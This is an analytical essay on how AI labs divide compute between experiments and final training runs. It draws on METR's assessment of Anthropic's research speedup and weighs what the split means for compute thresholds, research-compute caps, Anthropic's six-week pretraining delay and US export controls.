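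### Moving chips between uses

A lab that ran short of experiment compute could take chips from its final runs, but it would gain little. In 2024, canceling every final run would have freed about $0.5 billion to add to the other $4.5 billion in compute spending, an increase of 11%. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would have sped up software progress by 5%, and by only 11% even if compute were the only constraint. At MiniMax, where final runs took an estimated 22.6% of development compute, canceling them would have added 29% to the rest.

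Moving chips the other way, from experiments to final training, makes a much bigger difference. If OpenAI had put its whole $5 billion into a single run, that run would have been about ten times as large as all its 2024 final runs combined and nearly 13 times as large as GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI would have had to choose the design without that year's experiments.

Labs could free up more chips for experiments by diverting them from serving customers than from final training runs. Diverting all of OpenAI's 2024 inference spending would have increased its other compute spending by 40%. By 2025, when inference and development were about equal, doing so would have roughly doubled research compute, and Greenblatt's formula implies that progress would have sped up by close to 40%. But OpenAI would have lost the revenue that helps pay for its chips.

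### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic provides more direct evidence on whether experiment compute is holding back research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time employees inside the company for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

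METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 could mean Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Overall, METR judges that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

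METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted it, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the 80% figure would be uncertain even with full access.

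The speedup may have another explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments by a pseudonymous writer, points out that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, possibly because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI accounts for most of the current speedup.

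### How much of the speedup was compute?

If AI did cause most of the doubling, it must have sped up researchers by considerably more than two times. Cotra reasons that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so for overall progress to double, software progress would have to be perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times allowing for some uncertainty. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, and only labor has sped up, the labor speedup has to be the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times.

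That calculation assumes that experiment compute did not grow faster than before. Tadepalli thinks it probably did, because a lab has a strong incentive to buy more compute when its researchers suddenly have more ideas to test. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but experiment compute could still have grown faster.

His decomposition follows from Greenblatt's formula. If AI makes labor K times as productive and the lab also multiplies its R&D compute by K, progress rises by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which is K. The exponents assign 55% of the credit to labor and 45% to compute. Applied to the 80% that METR attributes to AI, this split gives 44% to AI and 36% to compute, with 20% left for other causes. Growing compute in step with labor also reduces the labor speedup needed to double software progress to 2 times, from 3.5 times if compute grows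 only as fast as before.

The smaller speedup fits the public evidence better. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that if the new code was as good as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled what each researcher could do.

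Tadepalli's result depends on Anthropic being able to buy more compute without the price rising much. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, reports that AI's share would reach 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling. Greenblatt's formula gives nearly the same threshold, but only if the 80% is a share of what AI and compute contributed together. If 20% is still set aside for other causes, AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 64%. AI's share would also be higher if Anthropic had responded slowly, but it would reach 80% of the combined contribution only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli considers very unlikely.

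The weights may also be wrong. According to Barlark, Epoch AI's estimates suggest that labs spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, labor's weight should be below 0.55 and AI's share below 44%.

The weakest point is the assumption that growth in Anthropic's research compute sped up at all. Compute was already growing during the earlier period, so ordinary growth can't explain an acceleration. Until mid-2026, Anthropic's total compute spending grew at close to the fourfold yearly rate that Josh You estimates. It rose much faster in the third quarter, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of this went to research. Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from what a sensible company would do. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", which suggests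 that experiments had become a scarcer input than code.

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labor could speed up software progress by only 2.2 times, less than the 2.5 to 3 times that Cotra thinks a doubling of overall progress requires. An elasticity that low would be hard to defend if AI produced nearly all of that speedup while research compute followed its old trend. But METR's finding is compatible with labor and compute being strong complements if research compute grew much faster than before, or if the true acceleration was closer to 1.4 times.

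METR expects no significant bottleneck in experiment compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months. Tadepalli agrees, because Anthropic can buy more compute. But Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, so the forecast is weak evidence about whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

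## What the split means for compute rules and pauses

Current AI laws count the operations that went into a single model and place duties on the developer if the total is high enough. Since final training runs use a minority of development compute, most of a lab's computing is never counted. A government could also limit a lab's supply of research chips by law, but current AI laws don't try to.

### What the thresholds count

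The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the Act's preamble, the total is cumulative and includes pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other computation meant to improve the model before deployment. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how to estimate the total from either the chips used or the model's size and training data.

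Synthetic data made for a model therefore counts. Ablations are harder to classify, because a test used to choose the data mix improves the final model. But the natural reading covers only computation that feeds into the model itself, which excludes trial models and failed runs that the developer throws away. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

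California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, experiments or failed runs. Developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

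A single experiment usually uses far less compute than either threshold. Hugging Face's standard ablation took about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, estimated with the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. About 37,000 such ablations would add up to the EU's threshold.

### How much fits under the line

The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 on development compute outside final runs would have bought 2.25 billion H100-hours at $2 each. At 30% utilization, they would have supplied about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for 24 runs just under California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP or 240 just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. These assumptions are generous, since experiments use chips inefficiently and OpenAI may have paid more. At $3.60 an hour and 15% utilization, the same money would have bought 6.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for six runs just under California's threshold.

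Budgets have grown a lot since then. By You's estimate, Anthropic's budget for the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $10 billion. If a fifth of that went to experiments, it could have paid for about ten runs of just under 10²⁶ FLOP each, at $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilization.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that 24 medium-sized models don't add up to one very capable model. A threshold is meant to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and the most capable ones still come from large runs. Assuming the midpoints of Epoch AI's estimates and 30% utilization, GPT-4.5's final run used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put it above both thresholds. A developer can also work out a run's compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. A rule that covered every experiment would add paperwork for thousands of tiny, harmless models.

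This is a good defense of using thresholds to find capable models, but a weaker defense of using them to control progress, because experiments produce methods that reduce the compute the next model needs. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a speculative 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, the OpenAI model it followed. R1 would have been below both thresholds, and o1 would have been above the EU's. The Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk on other grounds, but only if someone notices the model first.

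### Regulating companies, chips or research

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating companies whose total spending on AI research and development passes a threshold. The rules would cover all of a company's activities, including its security and its internal use of AI. At an illustrative threshold of $1 billion a year in development compute, OpenAI would have qualified in 2024 however it divided that compute between experiments and final training runs, while MiniMax and Z.ai would have been far below. The main drawback is that the rules would miss a small company that cheaply copied a dangerous model. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as AI research at a company like Google, and stop companies from moving that research to affiliates or contractors to avoid the rules.

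Governments can also count chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments can use compute to monitor developers, steer resources toward beneficial uses and enforce prohibitions. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on data center clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 101,000 H100s, so the 63,000 chips in the midpoint estimate for GPT-4.5 would have fallen below the threshold. A lower threshold would cover experiments as well as final runs, but it would also cover many companies that don't build frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A register of chips also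 wouldn't show whether a cluster was training models or running them for customers.

A limit on development compute would require companies to report what they use their chips for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. Its main category, "capabilities R&D", includes experiments, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with any of these. That is close to development compute as a whole, so a lab couldn't escape a limit by splitting a large run into small ones. Anthropic's one-week snapshot from July is a much rougher version of the same idea.

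Larsen and Dean admit that they can't define capabilities research precisely, since much safety work also makes models more useful. A company could misclassify projects or rent chips that it doesn't report. In the longer web version, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest a report every two weeks describing about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research. They think that, with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

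In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every limit on AI research needs this kind of audit, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The reports could also support rules that set minimums. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish in full. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including final training runs.

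OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would catch a lab that had learned from its experiments how to train a better model with the same FLOP. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game the measure, and Pachocki himself lists advances outside pretraining as a blind spot. Much of the recent progress in reasoning came from post-training.

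The most restrictive option is a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² and require countries to register any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s at 30% utilization would take almost seven years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, since better algorithms would make any fixed limit on FLOP less effective over time. This deals with experiments more directly than the other proposals do. But the United States and China would have to agree to the treaty, and governments would have to police what scientists work on as well as what they build.

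### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic delayed a large training run while the rest of its research continued, which is roughly the effect a rule aimed only at final runs would have. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining, not to all of the company's research.

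Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, delaying the pretraining run pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Stopping all research for six weeks would presumably have delayed them by about six weeks, so delaying the pretraining run achieves only 5% to 7% of what a full stop would.

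The median alone doesn't show that experiments made up the difference. Anthropic's existing models also kept working on research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same takeoff model to study another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a lab uses each new model for its own research. They found that the delay stays short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The same reasoning may apply to a late pretraining run. If the new model would have made research 5% to 8% faster than the old one, getting it six weeks late would set research back by two to three days.

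The delay also happened only once. Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period for every new model throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times the effect of the six-week pause.

If Anthropic moved the chips reserved for the run to experiments, that could also have sped up software progress. GPT-4.5's run used about 8% of OpenAI's development compute for the year, but it lasted only about four months, so it used roughly 23% while it was under way. Giving that share to experiments would increase their compute by 30%, and under Greenblatt's formula software progress would go about 12% faster. Over six weeks, that would add around five days of progress. But the postponed run needs its chips in January, so most of the gain would disappear then.

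Amodei presented the delay more as time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment than as a way to slow progress. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from teams that advance the frontier, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The pause could be worthwhile for those reasons even if it hardly changed when dangerous capabilities arrive.

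### Capping research compute

Tadepalli concludes that the evidence from Anthropic's speedup favors rules restricting development compute. If more compute caused a large part of the speedup, as he infers, limiting development compute would slow the lab in a way that limiting the size of a single run would not. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

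In their made-up example of a company's report, capabilities research takes 64% of compute. Cutting that to 15% with the same labor would reduce software progress to 52% of its previous speed under Greenblatt's formula. The speed would fall to 40% with an elasticity of 0.5, and to 60% with Whitfill and Wu's figure of 2.58. The disputed elasticity therefore affects the immediate slowdown from a cap less than it affects the chance of an explosion. Under Greenblatt's formula, a lab would need 3.3 times as much labor to make up for the lost compute. Using AI systems as the extra researchers would be difficult, because the chips they run on would count toward the same 15%.

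In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as similarly good to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while the benefits of a waiting period last longer.

### Can followers skip the experiments?

All of these rules are less useful if a company elsewhere can copy the leaders' results. If OpenAI's final runs used a tenth of its development compute, a company that copied its methods perfectly could have made the same models with a tenth of the compute. Denain and Wu point out that followers can learn from publications and rumors, study a released model's behavior, or train on its outputs. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models.

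A company that skipped experiments would probably spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. The dollar amounts are more suggestive than the shares.

| Company | Final runs | Rest of development compute | OpenAI's rest, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $480 million | $4.5 billion | 1 |
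| Z.ai | $27 million | $189 million | 24 |
| MiniMax | $32 million | $109 million | 41 |

Both followers spent a tiny fraction of what OpenAI spent on experiments, but their final runs were also 15 to 18 times cheaper. A company that trains smaller models can skip most of the leader's experiments and still have the same ratio of experiment spending to final-run spending. The figures can't show how much of the saving came from copying and how much from building less ambitious models.

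Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even if a follower knew every detail of a new model on the day it came out, it would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in that time. Training on a stronger model's outputs looks more promising, and Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute needed severalfold. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics exam, against 79.8% for R1 itself. But the smallest model trained this way, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%. Followers probably still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

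The split between experiments and final runs affects how well American export controls work. Restricting sales of advanced chips to China limits experiments, final runs and serving customers together, including the small runs that a training threshold would miss. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times China's AI compute, and argues that this advantage will matter more as chips start to do the work of researchers. The gap would hold Chinese companies back severely if they had to repeat every experiment. If they could copy all the results, they would need only enough chips for the final runs, and a ninth of the compute might nearly cover those, with little left for customers.

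Smuggling and cloud rental weaken the controls, and ideas can spread to other countries even when chips don't. Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that thieves could take a lab's algorithmic discoveries even if the lab never builds a dangerous model. Lifland and colleagues conclude that limits on American research would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.
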